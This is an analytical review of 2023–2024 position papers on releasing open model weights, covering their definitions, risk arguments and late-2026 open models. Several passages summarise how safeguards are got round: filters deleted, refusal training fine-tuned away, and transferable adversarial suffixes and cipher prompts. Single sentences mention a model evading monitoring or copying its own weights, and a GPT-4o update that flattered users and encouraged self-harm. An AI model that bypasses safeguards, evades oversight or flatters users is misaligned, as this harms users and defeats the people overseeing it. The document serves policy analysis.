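# Position papers of 2023 and 2024 on open-sourcing highly capable foundation models

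## The debate over open model weights and the papers compared here

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model behind chatbots. Some companies keep a trained model on their own computers and sell access to it, while others publish the model's weights in a file that anyone can download. In 2023 and 2024, governance researchers, academics and companies wrote a series of position papers on whether developers should continue to publish weights as models grew more powerful.

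### What weights are, and what a download allows

A model's weights are the numbers that specify how an input, such as a sentence describing a picture, turns into an output, such as the picture itself (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*). During training, a computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model does its task well. Weights are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of Llama 2, Meta's family of language models, at 3.3 million hours of processor time, or about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices. According to the Seger paper, a weight file is usually under 256 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick.

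To run the model, a downloader also needs its architecture (the code that defines its structure) and inference code (the software that feeds it inputs and collects its outputs). Developers who publish weights generally publish the architecture too, and Seger and colleagues note that other people can easily write the inference code or have a chatbot write it. A lack of hardware or expertise is a more serious obstacle, especially for the largest models.

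Most users of a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, reach it through a web page or an API, which sends requests to the provider's computers and returns the answers. The provider can read, filter and limit those requests, and can close accounts. Someone who has the weights doesn't need a provider. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and a researcher can look at the model's internal activity, which an API normally hides. Anyone with some skill can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change what it does, and nobody inspects that data. Users can also remove safeguards. According to Seger and colleagues, deleting a single line of code removes the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

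The contrast is a little less sharp in practice. Kapoor and colleagues note that by January 2024 OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5, one of its closed models, though on its own terms. They also note that many people run open models on specialised hosting services whose operators know what is running on their machines, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. No such arrangement exists for a model on a private computer.

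The opposed papers agree that a developer cannot take back a release. It can ask download sites to remove the file, but people who already have copies can keep and share them. Seger and colleagues add that a developer that finds a dangerous flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and someone exploiting the flaw has good reason not to. A company that keeps a model closed can still release it later, but CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, observes that nobody can close or effectively contain a model after opening it.

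### Solaiman's gradient of access

Between a model that no outsider can touch and one whose every part is public lie several other arrangements. Irene Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, put them in order. She worked at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, and placed each system by the way its developer first released it:

1. Fully closed: only the developer can use the system, as with Google's image generator Imagen.
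2. Gradual or staged: the developer releases the system in steps over a period of time, as OpenAI did with the language model GPT-2.
3. Hosted: outsiders type requests into an interface on the developer's servers, as with the image generator Midjourney.
4. Cloud-based or API: outsiders can build the model into their own software but never hold it, as with OpenAI's GPT-3.
5. Downloadable: outsiders get the weights while the developer may hold back other parts, such as training data, as with Meta's OPT-175B.
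6. Fully open: weights, data, code and documentation are all public, as with BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than a thousand researchers built together.

More open release makes outside audit and research easier but control harder. The steps do not quite form a single scale, since staging concerns time and the others concern the means of access. Solaiman also treats gating, the choice to admit only selected people, as a separate decision that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or a download. She considers gated downloads unreliable because researchers share files within their own circles, but still worth having as a barrier. Her paper came out in February 2023, a month before Meta's gated download failed.

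Most of the position papers reduce this gradient to two classes, divided between the fourth and fifth steps. Kapoor and colleagues call their version of the split reductive but useful, because a developer who crosses that line irreversibly gives up exclusive control over what people do with the model.

### Events from 2019 to 2023

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers whose learned values are the weights). It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. By then, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*,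 had found minimal evidence of misuse. Some people in the online forums they watched had discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the talk had died down by May. The researchers acknowledged that they could not see what states or skilled criminal groups were doing. Meanwhile, a group at Brown University had built and published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. The episode is consistent both with the view that the delay was useful and with the view that there was little to be cautious about.

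Stable Diffusion was the debate's first clear case of harm. Stability AI released the weights on 22 August 2022. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, stressed that people could download the whole model, unlike OpenAI's DALL-E, and run it at home with a good enough graphics card. Solaiman describes a staged release that a leak of the weights cut short after 12 days, while Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* presents the publication as the next step after a release to researchers. The company included a safety classifier to remove unwanted images and told users they could adjust it. According to Kapoor and colleagues, users easily got round the filters, and pornography made with offshoots of the model soon spread online, including images that resembled real people who had not consented.

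Meta then released LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave to researchers for non-commercial use, approving applications case by case. About a week later, in early March 2023, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the leak made LLaMA the most powerful language model available to the public. Meta defended its approach as a balance of "responsibility and openness". According to *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I. research* (Guzman, 2023), it also said it would not give up open research. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with their concerns about the release strategy.

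In July 2023 Meta stopped restricting access and published the weights of Llama 2. The licence did not allow commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and it barred everyone from using the model's outputs to train other large language models. OpenAI and Anthropic offered GPT-4 and Claude 2 only through their own services. Governments were also becoming an audience for arguments about open weights. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and in October 2023 a White House executive order gave the US Department of Commerce 270 days to report on models with widely available weights.

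### The papers

Elizabeth Seger and more than twenty co-authors published their paper in September 2023. Seger worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an AI policy research organisation, and other co-authors came from institutions including Cambridge, Harvard Law School, the Brookings Institution and the Montreal institute Mila. They grant that open-sourcing has so far done more good than harm for most software and AI. But they argue that the risks of open release may outweigh the benefits for some highly capable models likely to appear soon, and that developers should not open-source those models, at least at first.

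The Kapoor paper, dated 27 February 2024, has 25 authors. Its two lead authors were at Princeton and Stanford, and their co-authors included staff of Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla AI and the open research group EleutherAI. They hold that open models bring significant benefits, with caveats, and that existing research is too weak to show how much risk these models add beyond that from closed models and older technology. The added risk could still be large, and the authors judge that it already is for nonconsensual sexual imagery of real people.

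Two papers led from the University of Oxford take the most favourable view of open-sourcing. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, April 2024) argued for responsible open-sourcing while AI develops along its present course. A longer version, *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, May 2024), concluded that the benefits outweigh the risks overall and extended the case to a later stage with dramatically more capable AI. A reader could accept both the short Eiras paper and the Seger paper if the models that worry Seger and colleagues lie beyond the stage that the short paper covers. The long Eiras paper cannot be reconciled with the Seger paper in this way, because it covers the later stage too.

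Besides these four papers, several shorter texts contributed to the debate in 2023. In July, GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and three other organisations published *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, which asked legislators for rules that volunteers and small developers could meet. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, published in October, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues concluded that it would, based on a hackathon with Llama 2. The same month, Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, published a draft of its *PAI Model Deployment Guidance* for developers, which recommends restricting access to the most advanced models at first and offers separate guidelines for open ones. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*,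 also from October, acknowledges that people can abuse open models but calls openness "an antidote, not a poison".

Zuckerberg made the corporate case for open release in an open letter of July 2024, arguing that it was good for Meta as well as for everyone else. A year later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* that Zuckerberg now cited risks from superintelligence as a reason for restraint.

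| Text | Date | Authors' base | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI and five others | July 2023 | Open-source companies and non-profits | The EU should not burden open development |
| Seger and colleagues | September 2023 | GovAI, with many co-authors elsewhere | Some coming models will be too risky to open at first |
| Gopal and colleagues | October 2023 | Biosecurity researchers, among them Kevin Esvelt of MIT | Open weights will spread access to pandemic agents |
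| Partnership on AI | October 2023 | Multi-stakeholder non-profit | Restrict the most advanced models until safeguards work |
| Mozilla | October 2023 | Signatories from research, industry and civil society | Openness makes AI safer |
| Kapoor and colleagues | February 2024 | Princeton and Stanford, with companies and non-profits | Benefits are significant; evidence of added risk is thin |
| Eiras and colleagues, short paper | April 2024 | Oxford, with co-authors elsewhere | Open responsibly in the near and mid term |
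| Eiras and colleagues, long paper | May 2024 | Oxford, with co-authors elsewhere | Benefits outweigh risks, in the long term too |
| Zuckerberg's letter | July 2024 | Meta | Open release is good for Meta and the world |

Some of these authors worked for companies with a stake in the outcome. Meta publishes open models, and GitHub and Hugging Face host them, though the Kapoor paper includes a note that its authors speak for themselves and not for their employers. Eiras and colleagues point to interests on the other side of the debate, remarking that calls for tighter regulation came in particular from some of the large companies leading AI development.

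The authors do not divide neatly into camps, however. Unsurprisingly, at least nine of the Kapoor paper's authors signed the Mozilla statement. But Seger and colleagues thank Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Peter Cihon of GitHub for comments on their draft, and both later co-wrote the Kapoor paper. When Partnership on AI (2023) announced its guidance, those who sent messages of support included Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a co-author of the Seger paper, and Joelle Pineau, who ran AI research at Meta and soon afterwards co-wrote the Kapoor paper.

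## Which models each paper was about

The four main papers are about different sets of models. Seger and colleagues focused mainly on models that nobody had built yet. Kapoor and colleagues covered every foundation model with public weights, however weak, while Eiras and colleagues graded each part of a model separately. Some of the apparent disagreement over "open-source AI" arises because the papers discuss different models and time periods.

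| | Seger and colleagues | Kapoor and colleagues | Eiras and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Highly capable foundation models | Foundation models of any capability | Generative AI, with grades for language models only |
| Test of openness | Public architecture and weights | Widely available weights | A grade for each component |
| Role of the licence | None | May restrict uses | Scores up to five points |
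| Period | Mainly the near future | Evidence to early 2024, with a method meant for later models too | Near and mid term; the long paper adds the long term |
| Left out | Narrow models, such as drug-design tools | AI takeover scenarios | In the short paper, the time after a dramatic jump in capability |

### Public weights, whatever the licence

Among programmers, "open source" has meant since 1998 that a program's licence meets ten criteria, including free access to the source code, permission to make derived works and no discrimination against particular users or fields. Llama 2's licence doesn't meet them because it bars the very largest companies from commercial use. The Open Source Initiative, which certifies open-source licences, criticised Meta's use of the label as false and misleading.

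Seger and colleagues report this dispute but don't try to resolve it. They call a model open-source if anyone can download at least its architecture and weights free of charge. Their subject is harm, and a licence does little to prevent it, because a developer can hardly detect a breach on a stranger's computer and someone planning an attack will ignore the terms of use. They also think it matters what else a developer publishes. The training settings, for instance, could help outsiders make the model more capable, and possibly more dangerous. Training code without weights is of little use to most people, because the computing needed to train a leading model in 2023 cost $10 million to $100 million.

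Kapoor and colleagues use a slightly different definition, but it would classify nearly every model the same way. They define an open foundation model as one with widely available weights, a phrase also used in the US executive order of October 2023. The developer may exclude some users, for example by age, and may forbid some uses. It does not have to publish data or code, or release the model in stages.

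The papers differ on how capable a model must be to fall within their scope. Kapoor and colleagues set no minimum, and their examples run from BERT, an early, small language model, to Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. Seger and colleagues restrict their argument to "highly capable" models, which perform well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. They chose this term over the more common "frontier model" because the frontier moves, while a model that can help someone build a weapon keeps that ability after better models have overtaken it. Such a model also gets cheaper to reproduce. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, by an estimate they cite, and two years later an equally powerful model would in theory have cost $450,000.

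Seger and colleagues acknowledge that software can be dangerous without general ability. For example, researchers have shown that ordinary drug-discovery software can help design chemical weapons. Seger and colleagues ask for care with such narrow tools but don't cover them in their paper.

### The Eiras scale

In their short paper, Eiras and colleagues divide the making of a language model into twelve components. Training has three stages. Pre-training exposes the model to trillions of words and word fragments, supervised fine-tuning corrects it with a smaller amount of better data, and alignment adjusts it to human preferences. Each stage has its own code and data, which makes six components. Evaluation adds four more, the code and data for general tests and for safety tests. The last two are the inference code and the weights. They group the weights with the architecture and count them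 as data.

Every component gets a grade from 1 to 5. If the public can obtain the component, its grade depends mostly on the licence, with one point for each of five permissions: to use the component for research, to use it commercially, to modify it as desired, to copyright derived work, and to publish derived work under a different licence.

| Grade | Code | Data, including weights |
|---|---|---|
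| 1 | C1: not public | D1: not public |
| 2 | C2: public, licence with 0–1 points | D2: available through a paid API |
| 3 | C3: public, 2–3 points | D3: public, 0–3 points |
| 4 | C4: public, 4 points | D4: public, 4 points |
| 5 | C5: public, 5 points | D5: public, 5 points |

They applied the scale to 40 language models from 2019 to 2023. They chose models with many academic citations, many downloads or a high rating in Chatbot Arena, a public contest where people compare two models' answers, then added others for variety. Inference code and weights were balanced between open and closed. By the grades in their table, 23 of the 40 models had downloadable weights. Developers were much less open with training data, and least open with the code and data of their safety tests.

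The safety finding is based on few models, though. The table gives grades for automatic safety-testing code for only five models, all C1, and for safety test data for 13, nine of which are closed. Nearly all the other entries are "not applicable", which may mean either that the safety tests don't exist or that they are secret.

The long paper, which came a month later, adds five models: DBRX, Jamba, Command R, Command R+ and Llama 3. All five have downloadable weights, which brings the count to 28 of 45. Eiras and colleagues report a notable skew towards closed weights in their introduction, but in the chapter with the data they again report a balance, which the data support. They also changed the grade for the training code of Stability AI's Stable LM from C1 to C5 between the two papers, so a single grade deserves some caution. The grades also don't reflect written descriptions. The pre-training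 code of Falcon, GLM-130B and GPT-4 all gets C1, although the developers of the first two explained their training in detail and OpenAI did not.

The long paper reports a new finding, that open models perform worse than closed ones. Eiras and colleagues plotted each model's Chatbot Arena rating against the share of its components that were closed, and the most open models had the lowest ratings. Google's T5 was rated 877 and EleutherAI's Pythia 896, compared with 1,259 for GPT-4. But T5 dates from 2019, and the largest Pythia has only 12 billion parameters, so age and size could explain much of the difference. The plot also measures the openness of the whole pipeline, not just the weights. Llama 3, whose weights anyone could download but whose training code and data Meta kept private, was rated 1,210, well above the closed Claude 2 at 1,119.

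### Llama 2 under the three definitions

Seger and colleagues count Llama 2 as open-source because its architecture and weights are public, and Kapoor and colleagues use it as one of their standard examples of an open model. On the Eiras scale it is only "semi-open", and its licence earns three points out of five. The licence permits research and the copyrighting of derived work, and the graders also gave it the point for commercial use despite the cap of 700 million monthly users. It loses one point for restricting how users may modify the model and another for not letting them put derived work under a different licence. The inference code therefore gets C3 and the weights D3. The other eight components graded in the table are all closed.

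GPT-4's weights get D2, one step below Llama 2's, because people can pay to use the model through an API but can't download it. For someone worried about misuse, that step matters most. GPT-4 scores higher than Llama 2 on one component because OpenAI published general testing code under a free licence. Researchers can't trace either model's bias back to its training data, which the grades show but a simple division of models by access to their weights would hide.

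In 2023, Seger and colleagues named Llama 2 as an example of current practice, not as a model they wanted to keep closed. Their warning was about the models that would come next. Llama 2 was still strong for its time. In 2026, the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis described its largest version as the first open model to approach the frontier.

### Existing models and coming ones

Seger and colleagues are less clear about how soon the danger would arrive than their headline suggests. In a footnote, they write that they do not claim existing models are already too risky and make no prediction about the next generation. Elsewhere, they call it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to pose extreme risks, by which they mean significant physical harm or disruption of key functions of society. The two statements are compatible if the assumption is a rule for planning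 rather than a prediction.

The paper borrows a more definite marker from Anthropic, which sorts models into AI Safety Levels. The models of 2023 were at level 2, with early signs of dangerous abilities. The paper is mainly about level 3, which covers models that show a low level of autonomy, or models that would, if people had access to them, substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a world without language models. After tests with biosecurity experts, Anthropic had judged that the effect on biological misuse was probably small in 2023 but could become serious in two to three years, in 2025 or 2026.

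The stages in the Eiras papers have no dates. In the near term, people experiment with existing technology. In the mid term, they adopt it widely and developers scale it up predictably, without a radical improvement in capability. Developers also add agents and models that handle images as well as text. The long term begins when an advance makes AI dramatically more capable, perhaps through a new kind of architecture or more efficient use of data. The short paper's recommendation to open-source responsibly covers only the near and mid term.

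In the long paper, Eiras and colleagues identify the last stage with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that performs well on a wide range of cognitive or information tasks. This definition is very close to what Seger and colleagues call highly capable. Seger and colleagues want developers to prepare for such models in the next generation, whereas Eiras and colleagues call any discussion of AGI highly speculative and allow that it may never arrive, in which case the mid term would continue.

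Kapoor and colleagues set no cut-off date and expect others to repeat their analysis as models improve, but they limit the kinds of harm they consider. Their paper covers people who deliberately misuse a model, and a footnote excludes "speculative AI takeover scenarios", in which AI systems themselves would seize control. They did not assess takeover risk, so their paper does not support the view that it is low. They also acknowledge that their method misses dangers nobody has thought of yet. Seger and colleagues do include some related dangers, such as a model that evades monitoring, obtains money and computing power, or copies its own weights to another machine, though they too call these more speculative. The long Eiras paper addresses human extinction directly and argues that openness makes it less likely.

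### Which disagreements remain

The authors largely agreed about the language models that existed in 2023 and early 2024. Seger and colleagues thought these models had arguably not crossed the threshold for the most extreme risks, and Eiras and colleagues said in the short paper that catastrophic risks were not a substantial concern for existing models. Image generators were different because people had already done harm with Stable Diffusion. The Eiras list contains no image generators, so it omits the open models with the clearest record of harm.

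The short Eiras paper also creates a conflict through its wording. It cites Seger and colleagues as an example of calls to keep generative AI closed, though they made no such general call. Elsewhere it lists their work under research on a future shift in capability, which is fairer and fits the view that the two papers are compatible.

A weakness of that view is that dangerous abilities might come from ordinary scaling, without a breakthrough. They would then arrive in the mid term, when the short paper by Eiras and colleagues recommends openness but Seger and colleagues would want the model held back. Eiras and colleagues name no test score or task that marks the end of the mid term, so their stages cannot settle whether such a model should be released.

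Much of the apparent disagreement between Kapoor and colleagues and the Seger paper comes from the dates of the models they discuss. Kapoor and colleagues list the Seger paper's discussion of cyberattacks among the studies that do not demonstrate an added risk from open models. But their finding that evidence was thin in February 2024 does not contradict a warning about later models. Defining which models are meant cannot settle how a developer should act while the evidence is missing.

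The case in the long Eiras paper extends past the jump in capability, so it covers roughly the same models at the same stage as Seger and colleagues do, but the advice is opposite. Eiras and colleagues oppose restrictions on the development of open models and want safety practices to stay voluntary, while Seger and colleagues want governments to enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough. Eiras and colleagues are stricter about highly specialised AI tools for biology than about general models, and want developers of those tools to limit access where possible.

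### Open models near the frontier in late 2026

Seger and colleagues anticipated models that would combine broad, roughly human-level ability with weights anyone could download. The best open models now come close to the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models take to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

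When Moonshot announced its model in October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. He knew of no earlier open model that had scored so well against frontier models.

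Other measures show a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group that merges many benchmarks into one index, estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months. In *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. The private tests are probably more reliable, because public questions can end up in training data.

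Even with a lag of ten months, the open models of late 2026 would be far more capable than anything available when these papers appeared. Models as generally capable as those Seger and colleagues described now exist with open weights. Their reason for avoiding the word "frontier" has also held up, because a model can be months behind its rivals and still be very powerful.

An overall score cannot show how good such a model is at any one harmful task, so it does not settle whether the model is dangerous. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. Size is another barrier. The preceding version, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. That is over five times the 256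 gigabytes that Seger and colleagues gave as a usual maximum. Few people can run a model that large at home, though a company or a well-funded group can rent the machines.

The short Eiras paper's case for responsible open-sourcing applies to these models only if they are still the product of steady scaling. If they already amount to a dramatic jump, only the long paper's argument is left to support their release.

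## How open release was said to increase misuse

Seger and colleagues argue that a model becomes easier to misuse when its developer gives up the controls that an API provides. They recognize that misuse can also happen without open release, since criminals can build their own models and people can abuse a closed model whose safeguards are weak.

### What a downloader can undo or add

Filters are the easiest safeguard to remove. They are separate software that checks a model's inputs and outputs, and developers attach them to the inference code after training, so anyone who runs the model with different code runs it without them. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is harder to remove because it changes the weights, but a downloader can reverse it by fine-tuning the model on other examples. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems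 in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Giving a model a dangerous ability it never had is harder. The downloader has to assemble examples that teach the ability, pay for the computing and know how to train a model. Seger and colleagues think a graduate-level course in machine learning would provide enough knowledge, though experience helps when a training run goes wrong. Examples are harder to find for some kinds of harm than for others. Seger and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning can leave a model more dangerous than it was before its developer added any safety measures. A safety test of the released version therefore can't establish the worst the model could do after someone else fine-tunes it.

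Open weights can also make closed models easier to attack. In 2023, researchers used two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to search automatically for strings of characters that, when added to the end of a harmful request, made a model obey it. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, although the researchers had no access to those models' weights. Seger and colleagues conclude that opening one model can expose the weaknesses of others. The experiment supports both this conclusion and the one Eiras and colleagues draw from it, that closed models are vulnerable too.

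The opposing authors put more emphasis on the weaknesses of closed models' safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues agree that users can fine-tune away an open model's alignment, but note that similar problems arise when developers let customers fine-tune closed models. They say anyone comparing the two kinds of release should examine how well an API's safeguards work rather than assume that closed release is safer. In the long paper, Eiras and colleagues add that people have bypassed closed models' safeguards by writing prompts in a cipher or another language. They acknowledge that several studies found fewer safety problems in closed models, and conclude only that it is "not clear" that closed models are definitively safer.

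These examples show that a closed model's safeguards are unreliable, but not that they are worthless, since a provider that sees people using a new trick can still act against it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that monitoring also has limits. A provider may not be able to tell whether a request to find weaknesses in a piece of software comes from an attacker or from the person whose job is to repair it.

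The last step in the argument, which the opposing authors accept, is that the developer can't reverse a release. Eiras and colleagues reply that developers of closed models can lose control as well. One of Mistral's early customers leaked a model with 70 billion parameters, and some closed models run on customers' own premises, where the developer may be unable to withdraw them. But a developer can try to prevent a leak, whereas an open release always gives up control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) helps the case for openness a little by noting that removing a model from a hosting site such as Hugging Face significantly hinders many casual misusers, though not determined ones.

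### Training a model and running one

If running a powerful model were as expensive as training it, few people could misuse a download. Seger and colleagues use Llama-2-70B, the largest Llama 2 model, to show how far apart the two costs are. Meta reported that training it took 1,720,320 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one hour of work by one graphics processor. At $1 to $2 an hour, that comes to between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. (The estimate of $6 million by Kapoor and colleagues covers the whole Llama 2 family, and this model accounts for about half of the hours.)

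The finished weights fill about 129 gigabytes, so running the model takes two 80-gigabyte processors of the type Meta used. The pair rented for about $4 an hour in 2023. At that rate, renting them for 430,000 hours, or about 49 years, would have cost as much as the lower estimate for training the model.

The gap matters because the cost of training normally keeps most people from having such a model. Once Meta published the weights, anyone could run the model without paying to train it, and the only hardware cost left was the $4 an hour. Fine-tuning also starts from the finished weights, so it costs far less than building a dangerous model from scratch. Seger and colleagues expect these costs to fall further as computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. But the largest open models have since grown. Kimi K3, with its 1.4 terabytes of weights, would need at least 18 of the same processors,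 or about $36 an hour at the 2023 price.

Skill and cost still limit misuse. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that relatively few people can run and modify a highly capable model well, although the number is growing as more people study the subject and more tutorials appear online. They estimate that one 750-word prompt to Llama-2-70B cost between 0.2 and 6 cents, so a million of them would have cost between $2,000 and $60,000. However, cost does not prevent attacks that need only a few answers, such as disrupting a power grid, where finding one critical weakness may be enough.

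Eiras and colleagues put more weight on these limits. In the long paper they rate, by judgement rather than measurement, the skills and resources that an attacker needs for each kind of harm, first against one person and then at scale. They rate disinformation "low" for one target and "very high" at scale, because a large campaign needs many accounts and much network traffic, which platforms can detect. The ratings are useful mainly as a reminder that an attacker needs more than cheap computing. Zhang's master's thesis, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), is more systematic. It recommends that developers describe the attacker they have in mind before they test a model, by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. Otherwise, two evaluators who imagine different attackers can reach opposite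 conclusions about the same model.

### The analogy with open-source software

Defenders can download open weights as well as attackers, and in ordinary software this shared access has often worked out well. Both papers by Eiras and colleagues argue that developers could repeat the success of open-source software in generative AI if they followed clear principles for responsible release. They cite the use of open-source servers such as Apache and Nginx by over 60 per cent of websites, and a 2021 report for the European Union which found that the economic benefits of open-source software greatly outweighed its costs. This evidence is about adoption and economics, so it does not prove that open models will be secure.

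In security, the analogy with open-source software is that more people find and repair more flaws. Eiras and colleagues describe some work of this kind in AI. Outsiders have searched open training datasets for toxic content, researchers have shown how fine-tuning can make models safer, and Meta has published Llama Guard, a safeguard that others can use. The same research also showed how efficiently fine-tuning removes safeguards.

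Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, had examined this analogy before the debate over Llama began. They noticed that both sides of the argument about GPT-2 were borrowing ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term for warning a software company about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics replied that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Shevlane and Dafoe asked when a publication helps defenders more than attackers, and their answer depends on five factors:

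1. Counterfactual possession: whether attackers or defenders would get the knowledge without the publication. If they would, publishing it changes little for them.
2. Absorption and application capacity: whether attackers or defenders can understand the knowledge and have what they need to use it.
3. Resources for solution-finding: how many more people will work on a defence after the publication.
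4. Availability of effective solutions: whether a good defence is possible at all.
5. Cost of propagating solutions: how hard it is to get the defence to everyone who needs it.

The attackers who gain most are those who can use the published knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". For model weights, these are people who know how to fine-tune and can afford a few dollars an hour, but could never have paid for the training. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and want researchers to ask instead what decision they would like the whole field to make. Their framework covers only security, and they accept that other benefits of publication may outweigh a loss of security.

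#### A software bug

If a researcher finds a bug in a widely used web server, attackers may well find it on their own, because software has a constant supply of bugs and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. A public report therefore adds little to what they could learn. Attackers and programmers can both understand the report, and publishing it draws more programmers to the problem. They can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the bug completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Four of the five factors favour publication and the other is roughly neutral, at least once the company has had time to prepare the patch.

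Shevlane and Dafoe use a case from 2003 to show that publishing a security flaw helps defenders much less when the repair is expensive or doesn't exist. That year, a researcher explained how to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key to one of its doors. There was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up the master-key system, which building owners found useful.

#### A flaw in a model

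A language model may help with a dangerous request if someone words it in a certain way. Seger and colleagues think attackers can learn much more about such flaws from open weights than they could easily discover otherwise. For example, attackers can search automatically for strings of characters that make the model comply. Once one person has found a string that works, others can copy it without understanding it. Open release also lets more researchers look for a defence, but their work takes a lot of time and computing.

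A flaw in a model may have no effective repair. Researchers don't understand the inner workings of large models well enough to trace every failure to its source, and some faults, such as bias, come from training data that nobody can clean completely. Because a model's answers vary by chance, a developer can make a bad answer rarer but can hardly rule it out. Models also have trouble distinguishing a user's instructions from instructions an attacker has hidden in a document. Addressing some kinds of misuse requires changes in society as well as in the model. Even if researchers find a repair, it still has to reach every copy of the model.

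For these reasons, Seger and colleagues expect open release to increasingly favour attackers over defenders as models become more capable. They call this conclusion tentative because the balance will vary by model and use, and defences may improve. They are more confident in the weaker claim that openness favours attackers more in AI than in software. This comparison seems sound, but it doesn't by itself establish that any particular release would help attackers more than defenders.

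The paper also gives one argument for openness. It divides the problems of models into discrete bugs, such as an interface fault that exposes data, and complex safety challenges, such as an ability that appears unexpectedly after release. Developers can find and repair discrete bugs without publishing the weights, for example by paying outsiders who report them. Outside access helps more with the complex problems, because evaluators may have to fine-tune a model in many ways before its hidden abilities appear. Open weights therefore do most to reveal the flaws that are hardest to repair, and they reveal them to attackers as well as researchers.

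The question remains open in 2026. Zhang cites early polling of experts suggesting that AI may favour attackers in computer security, at least in the short term.

### Flaws that persist in copies

The second category of risk in the Seger paper can arise without a malicious user. Other developers build products on a foundation model, and those products may inherit its faults, such as bias or obedience to hidden instructions. The developers may give the model a task that its makers never tested, fine-tune it or connect it to other tools. An early example was AutoGPT, which connected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a loop in which they wrote their own follow-up prompts and worked towards a larger goal. Seger and colleagues add that later developers' changes can bring back a flaw that the original developer had repaired.

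Similarly, developers who build on ordinary open-source software usually don't install its updates, even when the licence requires it. Some don't know an update exists, and others find it doesn't work with the rest of their system. The record of open-source software therefore supports part of the Seger paper's case as well as the Eiras papers' optimism.

A software patch usually protects the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to a model often protects someone else and takes away something the user could do before. An artist who makes nude images with an image generator has a good reason to keep the version that allows them. The artist means no harm, but the old version stays in use with all its other flaws. Seger and colleagues add that some users may even have a reason not to report a weakness they find, since reporting it could get it removed.

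In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model it published in August 2025, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

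In the long paper, Eiras and colleagues suggest that the problem of uncorrected copies may shrink with time, because attackers will lose interest in old models when more capable closed ones appear. This is only partly convincing. The newer models are more useful, but their providers also monitor them more closely, which gives attackers a reason to prefer an old model that nobody monitors and that is still as capable as it was at release.

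### Safeguards that survive modification

In 2023, Seger and colleagues wrote that no method could reliably stop people from getting round an open model's safeguards. That remains true, but researchers have since found ways to make safeguards harder to get round. Casper and colleagues, including Seger and Rishi Bommasani, a co-lead author of the Kapoor paper, reviewed this work. They think any safeguard can be broken with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the practical aim is to make harmful changes sufficiently burdensome.

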